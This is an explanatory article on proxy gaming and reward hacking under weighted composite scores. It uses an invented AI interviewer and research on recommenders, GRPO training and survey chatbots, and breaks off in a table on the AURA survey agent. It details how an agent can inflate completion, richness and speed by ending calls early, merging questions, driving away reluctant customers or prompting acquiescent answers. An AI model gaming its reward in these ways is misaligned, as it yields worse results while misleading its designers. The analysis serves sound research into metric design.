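# How agents game a weighted score of completion, richness and speed

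## An agent scored on completion, richness and speed

Many automated systems use easily collected numbers, such as clicks on a page or minutes on a call, to guide what they do. Designers pick these numbers because they usually go along with something harder to measure, such as whether a customer got help. An agent, meaning a system that chooses its own actions, can then find ways to raise the numbers without improving what the designers care about, or while making it worse. This is called *proxy gaming*. It doesn't imply intent to deceive, because an agent with no notion of what its designer wanted can do it. It often happens when an agent's score is a sum of several easily collected numbers with fixed weights.

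The following example is invented, figures included. A subscription company has an AI voice interviewer that phones customers who cancelled and asks them why. Between rounds of calls the interviewer revises its own questions. The company wants reasons it can act on ("the app logged me out every week" is usable, "it wasn't for me" is not), and it would measure success as the number of usable reasons learned per 100 people invited. Finding that number takes a person with time to read transcripts. So the company has the interviewer maximise a score that software can compute from the call log:

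S = 0.5C + 0.3R + 0.2V

C is the share of invited people who finish. R is the mean number of words per answer divided by 60, capped at 1. V is 1 minus the length of the call in minutes divided by 15. Over time the interviewer tries three designs.

| Design | Completion C | Richness R | Speed V | Score S | Usable reasons per 100 invited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: ten questions | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.59 | 42 |
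| B: six good questions | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.675 | 48 |
| G: two vague, sympathetic prompts | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.875 | 15 |

Design B is a real improvement on A. Calls shrink from nine minutes to six. Answers get a little shorter, and each finished interview yields slightly fewer usable reasons (0.64, down from 0.70), but so many more people finish that the company learns more overall. S rises too, so an analyst who had seen only these two designs would reasonably conclude that it tracks what the company cares about.

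In design G, the interviewer drops its specific questions, remarks that cancelling must have been frustrating, and twice invites the customer to talk about it. Nearly everyone stays to the end of a three-minute call, and answers average 48 words, more than under either of the other designs. The score jumps to 0.875, but the company gets 15 usable reasons, less than a third of the number it got from B.

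Completion, richness and speed are *signals*, observable quantities that enter the score. The *composite score*, S, is the fixed weighted sum of these signals that the agent has to maximise. The *purpose*, or true objective, is usable reasons per 100 invited. A *proxy* is any measurable stand-in for the purpose, whether a single signal or the whole of S. G *dominates* both A and B, meaning it is at least as high on every signal and higher on at least one (here, all three). An *omitted quality* is something the designer values that no signal measures, such as whether an answer contains a reason. A count of usable reasons in a sample of transcripts would be a *held-out measure* if the company never used it to train the interviewer or to choose between designs. Without a held-out measure, the company would have no grounds to think G worse than B.

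### Why designers add signals up

The obvious remedy is to score the interviewer only on usable reasons. The main obstacle is the work needed to measure them. *Can AI interview?* (Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-led with human-led chat interviews of 41 university students. Characters, questions and minutes were easy to count, but to measure how specific the answers were, two people had to read a random sample of 400 question-and-answer pairs and score each on a five-point scale. They gave the same score to only 53% of the pairs, and their chance-corrected agreement (0.65) fell just short of the conventional threshold for drawing even tentative conclusions.

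The AI interviewer collected roughly 65% more text per interview, but Guven and colleagues detected no difference in specificity. With so few interviews, they could not rule out a difference of up to three quarters of a point. *AI Conversational Interviewing* (2024) reports that a voice-assisted interviewer also drew long answers, but the researchers still needed human coders to read the transcripts and judge whether the answers had substance.

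The subscription company also will not really know whether a reason was worth having until it has fixed the fault and watched cancellations for some months, which is too late for an agent that revises its questions every week. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) similarly explains that developers train language models against a substitute for true human preferences because those preferences are expensive, noisy and hard to observe.

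A designer still has some reason to reward finished interviews and short calls. *AI Telephone Surveying* (2025) reports on an AI interviewer that conducted a real opinion survey by phone, with 123 questions over about half an hour. Technical improvements between the two waves of calls coincided with higher completion and satisfaction, and people who received shorter questionnaires were more likely to report a good experience. The evidence on length is thin, since only 24 people answered the follow-up to the second wave.

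Adding the signals up also lets an optimiser rank any two designs. Three separate numbers often don't settle the ranking, because one design may give richer answers while the other has better completion and speed. Someone must decide how much richness a point of completion is worth. Setting fixed weights settles that trade-off once for every case, and gives a score that anyone can check with a calculator and a training algorithm can use directly.

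How the agent uses the resulting score depends on how the designer built it. One kind of interviewer drafts several complete question lists, tries each on perhaps 200 customers, computes S for each and keeps the list with the highest score. It needs no theory of why a list did well. B stays in place unless the agent drafts G, which then wins. *Optimisation pressure*, meaning how hard the agent searches for or is pushed towards a higher score, grows here with the number of drafts and with how far they can differ from the original.

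An interviewer trained by reinforcement learning has no such list. In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a reward, and shifts its *policy* (its rule for choosing what to do in each situation) towards the actions that preceded high rewards. Each call would produce a reward based on whether the person finished, how many words they spoke and how long the call took. If sympathetic vagueness led to a high reward in one call, the agent would become slightly more likely to use it in later calls. Over thousands of calls, it could move from B to G through small changes that nobody reviewed as a design. It could also learn to be vague only with customers who sound impatient, a tactic that a comparison of fixed question lists would miss.

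A company whose interviewer tests designs can read the winning question list before it goes live, whereas a company using a trained policy has no such list and has to infer the policy's behavior from transcripts.

### Goodhart's law

Economists and social scientists described this kind of failure well before anyone built an AI interviewer. It is best known as Goodhart's law, after a paper that the British economist Charles Goodhart gave at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975. *Problems of Monetary Management* (reprinted as Goodhart, 1984) reviewed the new approach to monetary management that the UK authorities had adopted in 1971, which had proved troublesome to operate.

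A later first-person account, *Goodhart's law* (2018), explains what had gone wrong in several countries at once. Central banks wanted to control inflation and needed an intermediate variable that they could manage. Each targeted the measure of the money supply that had so far shown the steadiest relationship with nominal incomes. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. Some decline was to be expected after the oil shock and the property boom and bust of those years, but the breakdown seemed most extreme for the measures that the banks had targeted. Goodhart commented that a regularity of this kind "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He calls this a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis, a caveat that people who cite it as a law tend to leave out.

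Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, probably described the problem before Goodhart did. He published *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (Campbell, 1976), a paper on social programmes, after presenting an earlier version in Hungary in May 1974. His claim, now called Campbell's law, is that the more decision-makers rely on a quantitative indicator, the stronger the pressures to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it is meant to monitor. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, credits Campbell and Goodhart with independent discoveries and puts Campbell's first. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, say only that Campbell "arguably" has precedence.

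The sentence most people know, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from *‘Improving ratings’* (1997, online 2009), a paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on the auditing of British universities. Strathern tightened a line from Hoskin's *The ‘awful idea of accountability’* (1996), which said that every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure.

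The interviewer example shows how these formulations differ. Goodhart's concerns the relationship between S and usable reasons, which used to rise together but stopped doing so under pressure. Campbell's adds harm to the activity itself, which is the larger loss for the company because it gets worse interviews as well as a misleading score. Strathern's version is the most quotable, but it claims too much. S was already a target when the interviewer moved from A to B, and it worked well then. It failed only later, depending on how far the search went and which designs it could reach.

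The monetary case also differs from the interviewer in whose behaviour changes. In Goodhart's account, a new control mechanism changes the behaviour of the people under control, who now have a reason to meet the target. The company's customers don't know about S. Here the agent changes its behaviour, and it would do so even if every customer behaved exactly as before.

Machine-learning researchers mostly use the terms *reward hacking* and *specification gaming*. Wang and colleagues trace reward hacking to Goodhart's law and list specification gaming among its synonyms or near-synonyms. The terms differ slightly in emphasis, since reward hacking refers to the reward signal and specification gaming to instructions that the agent follows literally while defeating their purpose. Proxy gaming covers both, and it also applies to an agent that only tests designs and receives no reward in training.

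Published definitions of reward hacking differ slightly. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. A proxy is therefore hackable if switching between even one pair of policies raises the proxy and lowers the true reward, as it does with B and G. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward under a base policy, the behaviour in place before optimisation. Reward hacking then means optimising the proxy until that correlation breaks down and the true reward falls below its level under the base policy.

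Suppose the interviewer had settled on a fourth design with a score of 0.80 and 45 usable reasons. That design scores higher than B but produces a worse result, so S is hackable under the first definition. Under the second definition, with A as the base policy, nothing has gone wrong, because the company has still gained three reasons per 100 invited. G fails under both definitions. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the first definition is limited, because showing that a proxy is hackable does not establish whether the policy an agent arrives at is beneficial, detrimental or disastrous. We can judge this for G only because the table has a column for the purpose.

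### A shopping feed with the same kind of reward

Real systems do use rewards of this form. Tang and Shang (2025), in *AURA*, score a survey chatbot by a weighted sum of four features of each answer, and an earlier system shows the whole arrangement at commercial scale. Zou, Song and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning to Optimize Long-term User Engagement in Recommender Systems*, built FeedRec, a recommender for the endless product feed of the Chinese retailer JD.com. After each item it shows, the agent receives

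reward = 1.0 × clicks + 0.005 × browsing depth + 0.005 × (β ÷ time until the next visit)

where browsing depth counts how far the shopper scrolls on and β is a constant that the designers set. Dividing by the time between visits means that a quick return earns more. Zou and colleagues say outright that the linear form is an assumption, and they read a quick return as a sign of satisfaction.

The weights strongly favor clicks. An average session in the data had 2.04 clicks and a browsing depth of 13.34, so clicks contributed about 2.04 to the reward and depth about 0.07. The smaller terms still had some influence. When Zou and colleagues raised the weights on depth and return time above 0.005, shoppers browsed more and came back sooner, but total clicks fell.

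FeedRec uses Q-learning, a reinforcement-learning method that estimates, for each possible recommendation, the immediate reward plus a discounted share of the rewards to follow. Training it on live shoppers would have meant showing them many bad recommendations, which Zou and colleagues judged too costly, so they used logs of past visits and a second neural network that simulated how a shopper would respond. The logs covered 17 days in July 2018 and about 470,000 users. The researchers trained on the first 15 days and evaluated on the last two, estimating the new policy's results by reweighting recorded sessions rather than running a live test.

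On those estimates, FeedRec reached 4.03 clicks per session when trained on all three signals, compared with 2.62 when trained on clicks alone. The composite reward also led to deeper browsing and faster returns. Even a version trained only to bring people back sooner got 3.72 clicks, far more than the version trained on clicks alone. Within the behaviour covered by the logs, the signals seem to have moved together, much as S and usable reasons did between A and B.

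It is harder to tell whether shoppers were better served. Zou and colleagues evaluated FeedRec on clicks, depth and return time, the same three quantities that made up its reward. A shopper who keeps scrolling because nothing suitable has turned up adds to depth just as a satisfied one does. The results show no sign that FeedRec gamed its reward, but they include no held-out measure that could have revealed it.

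## What a fixed weighted sum rewards

*Linear scalarisation*, a common default, combines several signals into one number by weighting and adding them. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) notes that most studies that train language models on several rewards first reduce them to a single score, in some cases with fixed weights. *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping* (2026), on recommendations at Pinterest, reports that many working systems apply one set of weights to every request for long periods. Adding signals this way affects what gets rewarded even when every signal measures exactly what the designer intended.

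### Constant exchange rates

In the interviewer's score, S = 0.5C + 0.3R + 0.2V, an agent gains 0.005 by raising completion one percentage point, adding one word per answer (0.3 ÷ 60), or cutting 22.5 seconds from the call. The weighted sum lets a gain in one component offset a loss in another. *Ratings and rankings* (Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli, 2011), a study of composite indices such as the Human Development Index, describes the ratio of two weights as a rate of substitution, meaning how much one variable must rise to make up for a unit fall in the other.

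These weights stay the same however scarce a signal becomes. A sixth word added to a five-word answer probably tells the company more than a 56th word added to a 55-word answer, but both add the same amount to the score. If completion fell to 20%, the company would presumably accept far fewer words to raise it, but the score would still treat one point of completion as equal to one word.

Suppose a chattier style adds eight words per answer and lowers completion by three percentage points. The score rises by 0.025, so the agent adopts the style. It will keep moving to chattier styles as long as each one makes the same trade-off and richness is below its cap.

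### Stated weights and effective weights

A component's effect on the score depends on how much it can vary as well as on its weight. Suppose completion, with a weight of 0.5, stays between 0.90 and 0.95 whatever the interviewer does, while richness can range from 0.2 to 0.9. Completion can then move the score by at most 0.025 and richness by 0.21, more than eight times as much. An agent maximising S would put most of its effort into getting people to talk, even though completion has the largest weight.

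Psychometricians Stanley and Wang introduced a measure of this in 1968. Paruolo and colleagues explain that a signal's *effective weight* is the covariance between its weighted value and the total score, divided by the variance of the total. Across the interviewer's designs A, B and G, the effective weights are 0.59 for completion, 0.27 for speed and 0.14 for richness. The effective weight of richness is less than half its stated weight of 0.3 because richness varied little and fell from A to B while the score rose.

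Paruolo and colleagues illustrate the problem with a university dean who gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administrative work. If the measures are uncorrelated, and publications have a variance of 7 while the other two each have a variance of 1, publications share 78% of their variance with the final score and the others under 2% each. The dean can standardise the measures so that their variances match. But if teaching and administration have a correlation of 0.7, each then shares 66% of its variance with the score, against 23% for publications. A researcher could fairly complain that publications influence the score less than the equal weights imply.

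Changing the weights doesn't always solve this. Paruolo and colleagues examined six real indices, including two university league tables. In most of them, because of the correlations, no set of non-negative weights could produce the importance the developers had stated. *Weights and importance in composite indicators* (Becker, Saisana and colleagues, 2017) later gave developers three tools for investigating the effect of their weights.

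An index describes an existing population, but an agent's score depends on variation the agent itself creates. If every past interviewer used the same script, richness will vary little in the logs and have a tiny effective weight until the agent finds a way to double it. For an agent, a signal's influence on the score depends on how far the agent can move it and how much doing so lowers the other signals.

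The choice of scale matters as much as the weights. R divides the word count by 60. If it divided by 120, each word would add half as much to the score, and a percentage point of completion would be worth two words. A common alternative, min-max normalisation, rescales each signal so that its lowest observed value becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. With the ranges above (0.90 to 0.95 and 0.2 to 0.9), a percentage point of completion would be worth 14 words, even though the weights would still be 0.5 and 0.3. Standardising by each signal's mean and spread avoids some of this problem, but if the company recalculated those figures every week, the same design could get a different score each time.

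Caps change the agent's incentives abruptly. Once answers average 60 words, further words add nothing to the score, and the agent can gain only through completion and speed. Correlation between signals also changes how much an action raises the score. From A to B, the call became three minutes shorter, which added 0.04 through speed, and completion rose by 15 points, which added 0.075. If more people finished because the call was shorter, then most of the reward for shortening it came through the completion term.

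The dean's first problem also appears in the training of language models. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) examines Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to a prompt and pushes the model towards those that score above the group's average. It includes a proof that when the signals in the score are uncorrelated, each signal's correlation with this push equals its standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total score. The most variable signal therefore has the most influence on training.

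Ichihara and colleagues then trained models to translate English into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability. Readability scores varied more than accuracy scores, at least for the one base model whose training they plotted. With Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, plain GRPO raised readability from 0.67 to 0.90 while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example the model wrote easy English instead of Japanese and still scored 0.99 for Japanese readability. A separate AI judge, not used in training, preferred the trained model's translations to the original model's in 35.6% of comparisons. When the researchers scaled each reward by its own spread before adding, that figure rose to 68.8%.

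The effect was milder with two other base models, where plain GRPO still beat the untrained version. The rescaling corrects only the balance between the rewards, so it does not fix a flawed reward, such as a readability formula that gives English 0.99.

How easily an agent can raise a signal also matters. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) trained models on mathematics problems with one reward for a correct answer and one for staying under 4,000 tokens (word fragments). The models quickly learned to be brief, and correctness dipped as they did. With a 7-billion-parameter model, cutting the weight on length from 1.0 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often it broke the limit. Overruns clearly increased only at 0.25.

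Weights may also matter little when optimisation pressure is low. In *GRACE-DS*, Tsymbalov, Epifanov and colleagues (2026) scored data-science agents with weights of 0.55 for predictive performance, 0.15 for planning and 0.30 for code quality. They tried alternative weightings, including one that swapped the weights for predictive performance and code quality, and none gave clearly different results on a hidden test. However, they used only one model and five tasks for this comparison, and didn't train the model on the reward.

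### Balanced options that no weights select

Suppose three specialist designs each score 1 on one signal and 0 on the other two, while a balanced design scores 0.3 on all three. If the weights sum to 1, the balanced design always gets 0.3, and each specialist gets the weight on its own signal. The largest weight is at least a third, so the specialist on that signal always beats the balanced design.

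None of the specialists dominates the balanced design, so it is *Pareto optimal*. If we plot each design as a point, with one axis per signal, maximizing a weighted sum is like sliding a flat sheet in from the high-scoring side until it touches a point. The weights set the sheet's tilt. The balanced design sits in a dent behind the three specialists, so the sheet touches a specialist first at any tilt. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) gives this geometric explanation of why fixed weights fail to reach such dents. At 0.34 on each signal, the balanced design would stick out past the specialists and win under equal weights.

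Experiments show the same thing. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) tested a Q-learning agent with 11 sets of weights, and the agent still missed solutions where the frontier curves inward. A method that tracks the whole set of undominated options found most of them.

Multiplying the signals favors the balanced design, which scores 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027, while every specialist scores 0. In a product, an extra unit of a signal is worth more the scarcer that signal is relative to the others. Another remedy is the Tchebycheff score, which judges an option by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point. With an ideal of 1 on every signal and equal weights, the balanced design's largest shortfall is 0.7 and each specialist's is 1. *GraphAllocBench* (2026) found that a smoothed version of this score performed best on badly dented frontiers. Calculating the score requires the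 ideal point, however, which an agent usually has to estimate as it learns.

Liu and colleagues used a partial product, giving the reward for brevity only when the answer was also correct, so a short wrong answer earned nothing. With their training method, which normalises each reward separately, accuracy on a set of hard competition problems rose from 53.1% to 57.7%. The share of answers over the length limit also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%, compared with 85.6% before any training.

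One defence of weighted sums is that an agent can randomise. If the company picks one of the three specialists at random for each call, it averages a third on every signal, which beats 0.3. *Learning Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Continuous Robot Control* (2024) uses linear scores for a similar reason. It relies on a result by Lu and colleagues that if the agent can use any stationary policy (a fixed rule, which may involve chance), the set of achievable averages is convex, so every Pareto-optimal policy is optimal for some weights.

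The mixture is optimal for some weights, but that doesn't mean the agent will choose it. Under equal weights, the mixture and the three specialists all score exactly a third, so the agent has no reason to mix. Under any other weights, at least one specialist scores higher than the mixture.

The average also may not be what the designer wants. One specialist keeps everyone on the phone for 15 minutes while they say nothing, another draws long answers from people who never finish, and the third ends the call at once. The mixture averages a third on each measure, yet no customer ever completes a substantive conversation. Averages are enough for a phone bill, which depends only on total minutes, but an interview needs these qualities together in the same call.

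With a product, the result depends on whether you average before or after multiplying. Multiplying the mixture's averages gives about 0.037, higher than the balanced design's 0.027, but averaging the products from each call gives 0. *gTLO* (2022) distinguishes the first calculation, the scalarised expected return, from the second, the expected scalarised return. For a weighted sum the two are always equal, so the score doesn't show whether good qualities occur together in the same call.

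Designers still have a practical reason to use sums. Q-learning, which Zou and colleagues used for FeedRec, adds up rewards step by step, and a weighted sum of signals can be split across steps, unlike a product of totals. *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives a small example in which outcomes are partly random and an agent has to keep one objective above a threshold, then minimise time. The agent chooses by mean values at each step and settles on a policy that another available policy dominates.

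### Dominance

Design G, the two vague prompts, poses a different problem, because it beats B, the six good questions, by 0.20 on every signal. For any positive weights, and for any other score f that increases in each signal:

S(G) − S(B) = 0.20w₁ + 0.20w₂ + 0.20w₃ > 0

f(B) = f(0.75, 0.60, 0.60) < f(0.95, 0.60, 0.60) < f(0.95, 0.80, 0.60) < f(0.95, 0.80, 0.80) = f(G)

The first line shows that when the weights sum to 1, G leads by 0.20 whatever they are, so reweighting can't narrow the gap. The second line covers products and every other formula in which raising a signal always raises the score. Multiplying the signals widens the gap, giving G 0.608 and B 0.27. Adjusting the weights more often doesn't help either. *ACT* (2025) recalculates a recommender's weights on a recurring basis, for instance daily, and the Pinterest framework chooses them for each request, but G would beat B under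 every positive set of weights they could produce.

To see what reweighting can do, suppose the interviewer also tries design H, a series of quick questions that takes 90 seconds, gets 12-word answers and yields few usable reasons.

| Design | C | R | V | Score with weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | Score with weights 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B: six good questions | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.675 | 0.66 |
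| H: quick questions | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.62 |
| G: two vague prompts | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.875 | 0.86 |

Under the original weights, H beats B because the company gives richness too little weight. Moving a tenth of the total weight from completion to richness puts B ahead. A higher weight on richness can expose H's weakness because it shows up in that signal, but G's weakness doesn't show up in any of the signals.

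Changing the weight on richness from 0.3 to −0.8 would rank B first, since B has the shortest answers of the original three designs. But the company would then be rewarding its interviewer for making customers say less. Reweighting can fix a wrong trade-off between signals, but to fix a wrong measurement, the company has to change what it measures, perhaps by adding a fourth signal on which G does badly.

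### Choosing engagement weights

Within those limits, some weights are much better than others. *Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) examines how a recommender should weight behaviours such as clicks and likes. Its model has one user and two producers, one of whom offers an item that the user would value more on reflection. The recommender predicts how likely each behaviour is for each item, adds up the weighted predictions and ranks the item with the higher total first.

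Each prediction of a user behaviour combines the item's true value, a bias specific to that behaviour, random error and any manipulation by the producer, such as a clickbait title. A behaviour has high *value-faithfulness* if users do it much more often for the better item than for the worse one. A like is more faithful than a click, because people also click on bad items. Noise is the variance of the prediction error. *Strategy-robustness* is how hard the behaviour is for producers to manipulate.

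The user does best when the better item ranks first as often as possible. That depends on the expected gap between the two scores relative to the noise in them, and the best weights turn out to be simple:

weight on a behaviour ∝ value-faithfulness ÷ variance

A behaviour that is twice as faithful as another but has four times the variance should get half the other's weight. Giving the most weight to the most meaningful behaviour can be a mistake if the system predicts it badly.

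Manipulation doesn't change the user's best weights. It is equally hard for both producers, and both gain the same from ranking first, so in equilibrium their efforts are equal and cancel out. The effort still leaves both worse off. They do better when the weights favour behaviours that are faithful and hard to manipulate. More noise can help or hurt them, because effort makes little difference when noise is very high and chance decides the ranking, and a small increase in score seldom changes the result when noise is very low.

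Milli and colleagues then applied the formula to a dataset of about 70 million web links shared on Facebook, using six reactions to posts. They estimated weights from each month of 2017 and used them to rank the next month's widely viewed links. They used the "love" reaction as a stand-in for value and judged the other reactions by their correlation with it. Their weights produced more of this value than the weights Facebook reportedly used at the time or weights based on faithfulness alone. Their top-ranked links also contained less misinformation and came from better-quality sites.

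The result for user value depends on assuming that "love" means value. The other two results are more convincing, because neither the fact-checkers' verdicts nor the ratings of site quality were used to set the weights. By the dominance argument, reweighting could push a misleading link below a sound one only if the misleading link scored lower on at least one reaction. The reweighting was also tested only offline, so no user saw the new rankings and no publisher could respond to them. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that producers' responses are hard to measure in practice.

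Their finding that manipulation doesn't hurt users depends on two evenly matched rivals whose efforts cancel out and don't change the items' true value. The interviewer has no rival, so nothing offsets the company's loss from the move from B to G.

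## How each signal can rise while its purpose fails

The company chose its three signals because it expects a good interview to do well on all of them. But the call log records only whether a call reached its end, how many words the customer spoke and how many minutes passed. An interviewer can improve each of these figures in several ways, some of which leave the company knowing less.

### Completion

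The company reads high completion as a sign that customers were willing to talk, including those who don't usually bother with surveys.

The easiest way to raise completion is to remove whatever makes people leave. If customers tend to hang up when asked what they now pay a competitor, the interviewer can drop that question. More people then finish, but the company learns nothing about what they pay.

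An agent that writes its own interview questions also decides what counts as finishing, so it can end the interview early. If it thanks the customer after the second question, the log still records a finished call. With a fixed list of ten questions, a call counts as finished only when the customer reaches the tenth.

Completion can also rise because reluctant people drop out before they are counted. Suppose the company divides completed interviews by the number of people who start, rather than the number it invites. Of 100 invited customers, 80 start and 60 finish, so completion is 75%. If the interviewer opens with a brusque warning that the call may take a while, perhaps only 50 start and 45 finish. Completion rises to 90%, while the number of completed interviews falls by a quarter. Dividing by the number invited prevents this, unless the interviewer also chooses whom to invite.

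Real surveys lose people early. In a web survey reported in *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing* (Barari, Angbazo and colleagues, 2026), 1,998 people began and 1,803 finished. People were randomly assigned to one of three versions. The first had no follow-up questions. In the second, a chatbot classified each answer and asked the person to confirm the classification. In the third, the chatbot asked people to elaborate or clarify. It used a fine-tuned model from the GPT-3 family and could ask at most one follow-up per question.

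Requests to elaborate raised dropout by two or three percentage points at the first question but had no clear effect later. Barari and colleagues suggest that people got used to the requests, or that the first one drove away those who wouldn't have got used to them. If the second explanation is right, the completion rate among people who got past the first question would look good because it excludes those who were driven away.

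The researchers kept recruiting until each version had 601 finished interviews, so counting finished interviews would show no difference between versions. But 88 people dropped out of one of the versions with follow-ups, compared with 43 for the version without.

Losing people can also improve other measures. Participants rated the survey at the end, so those who quit gave no rating, and Barari and colleagues expect the ratings to be too favourable as a result. The interviewer's richness signal has the same weakness if the company calculates it only from finished calls. Driving away the customers who say the least would then raise the average word count without making anyone else say more.

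Payment can also keep completion high whatever the questions are like. In *An Experimental Comparison of AI-Enabled Semi-Structured Interviews and Fixed Surveys*, a preliminary conference draft, Austin, Hohe and colleagues (2025) paid people a flat $3 to answer questions on immigration and tariffs. Of the 2,253 people who started, only 10 failed to finish, and all 10 left before reaching the part that could include an AI interview, so the completion rate is almost useless for judging the interviews.

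### Richness

The company takes long answers as a sign of detail. An interviewer can lengthen answers by repeating a question in different words or by inviting customers to talk about their feelings. Customers can talk at length about how annoyed they were without saying what annoyed them.

Because richness is measured as the average number of words per answer, an interviewer can also raise it by merging questions. A customer who would have given two answers of 25 words may give one answer of 50 to the merged question, which doubles richness although the customer has said the same amount. Sensible follow-ups can lower richness. A customer who would give 50 words in answer to a single question might give 120 across that question and three follow-ups. The customer has then said more than twice as much, but the average falls from 50 words to 30.

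Experiments have had mixed results on whether longer answers contain more information. Guven and colleagues' AI interviewer drew much more text than human interviewers did, but the answers were not detectably more specific. In Barari and colleagues' experiment, human coders who didn't know which version a person had received judged the elaborated answers to two opinion questions more specific and much more likely to include an explanation. They found no general increase in repetition. So asking people for more can make their answers more informative, at least compared with not asking.

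The same study used Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how far each person's choice of words differed from everyone else's. Elaboration did not increase this divergence and sometimes lowered it. Barari and colleagues took this as a sign that the extra words added little that was new to the sample. That reading may be too pessimistic. A person can give a new reason in common words, and a longer answer tends to look more typical simply because it contains more of the words everybody uses.

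Austin and colleagues compared AI interviews with a single fixed question asking why people held their position, and counted both the words and the reasons in the answers. The AI interviews drew 70 more words on immigration and 57 more on tariffs, more than doubling the length of the answers. People also gave 0.75 and 0.63 more reasons on average, which works out to roughly 90 additional words for each additional reason.

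The count of reasons probably favours the AI interviews somewhat, because the language model that did the counting used categories drawn from one set of AI interviews. It may have missed reasons that came up only in response to the fixed question. Even if the figures are right, an agent rewarded for words has no incentive to look for the ones that contain reasons, because it earns just as much for the other 90.

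A long interview can also change what people think. In Austin and colleagues' study, some people chose an answer about immigration from a scale, discussed it with the AI interviewer and later answered again on the same scale. They were 13 percentage points more likely to change their answer than people who had no discussion, and the difference for tariffs was 8 points. A fixed request for an explanation had smaller effects, of 6 points for immigration and 3 for tariffs. The study measured political opinions rather than memories of why someone cancelled a subscription, but a customer who left on a whim may similarly come up with a reason during a call if the company presses for detail.

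### Speed

The company means the speed signal to show that the interviewer respects people's time. Some ways of shortening a call are harmless, such as running the interviewer on faster software so that customers wait less between questions. Others cut the time customers spend thinking. For example, the interviewer can ask only questions that customers can answer without trying to remember anything, suggest an answer for them to accept, or move on at the first pause.

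Barari and colleagues note that survey researchers sometimes treat quick answers as a sign of inattention, but caution that some people simply answer faster than others. The company's score rewards speed whether or not the person is paying attention.

When a chatbot asks a quick confirmation question, people may accept a category that human coders would reject. In the second version of Barari and colleagues' survey, the chatbot might decide that an answer about groceries concerned the cost of living, then ask whether that was correct. When it assigned a category, people accepted it 92% to 96% of the time, depending on the question. Human coders checked samples of 100 answers per question and agreed with only 61% to 91% of its categories. Fewer than 5% of people said that none of the categories fitted, but coders said so for 10% to 40% of answers.

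Barari and colleagues attribute the gap to acquiescence bias, the tendency to say yes to whatever an interviewer suggests. Confirmation questions had no detectable effect on dropout at any single question or on how people rated the survey. An interviewer that relied on them could therefore score well on completion and speed while recording its own guesses as the customer's reasons.

If the company includes abandoned calls in the speed signal, a call that the customer ends after 30 seconds gets a speed score of 0.97. The lost completion would normally lower the interviewer's total score by more than the speed signal raises it, but the speed signal would still reduce the penalty for annoying someone.

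### How the signals interact

Useful follow-up questions usually raise richness and lower speed. Barari and colleagues found that interviews with requests to elaborate lasted about six minutes on average, compared with three without follow-ups. The chatbot asked a follow-up after at least 96% of first answers, so even people who had already answered fully spent extra time. In Austin and colleagues' experiment, the median survey took under 7 minutes with only multiple-choice questions and 14.5 minutes when an AI interview came first. Satisfaction hardly changed, and many people left positive comments about the AI interviewer, so the extra time is not always a burden.

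Three additional minutes lower S by 0.04, and losing two or three more customers per 100 lowers it by another 0.010 to 0.015. Each additional word per answer adds 0.005, so an interviewer would need 10 or 11 more words per answer to make such follow-ups worthwhile. It could get them by asking which feature failed or how the failure made the customer feel.

Asking fewer, vaguer questions avoids the trade-off between richness and speed, because richness is an average per answer while speed depends on the whole call. A customer who gives one answer to each question speaks 216 words in design B, which has six good questions (6 × 36), and 96 words in design G, which has two vague prompts (2 × 48). Richness rises from 0.60 to 0.80 even though the customer says less than half as much. Speed also rises because the call is shorter, and completion rises because customers have little reason to hang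 up when there are only two easy prompts.

Adding other signs of engagement may not reveal the difference. *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did* (Kobler, Clemson and colleagues, 2026) examined 500 conversations between university students and AI systems. It scored engagement as a weighted sum of the number of turns (0.40), how often students followed up on an answer (0.25), references to earlier parts of the conversation (0.20) and acknowledgements such as "I see" (0.15). A language model separately rated how far students were exploring ideas rather than seeking answers.

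One tutor that guided students with questions averaged 0.72 for engagement and 0.38 for exploration, while an unrestricted assistant averaged 0.71 and 0.15. A designer who saw only the engagement scores would have found the two systems nearly identical. Across all the guided tools, 15.5% of conversations were mainly exploratory, compared with 2.0% for the unrestricted assistant. The tools may not have caused this gap, because the students took different courses and used the tools for different purposes. Kobler and colleagues also did not train any system to raise engagement.

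### AURA, an interviewer that learns from a composite score

Tang and Shang built an agent much closer to the company's interviewer. AURA conducts text surveys about university life and adjusts its questions within each conversation to raise the following score:

Q = 0.20 length + 0.20 self-disclosure + 0.35 emotion + 0.25 specificity

Each feature runs from 0 to 1. Software calculates all four as soon as a person answers.

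| Feature | What the software records | A way to raise it without better information |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Words divided by 29, up to 1 | Repeat the same complaint |
| Self-disclosure | First-person pronouns divided by 3, up to 1 | "I don't know, I guess, I have no opinion" |
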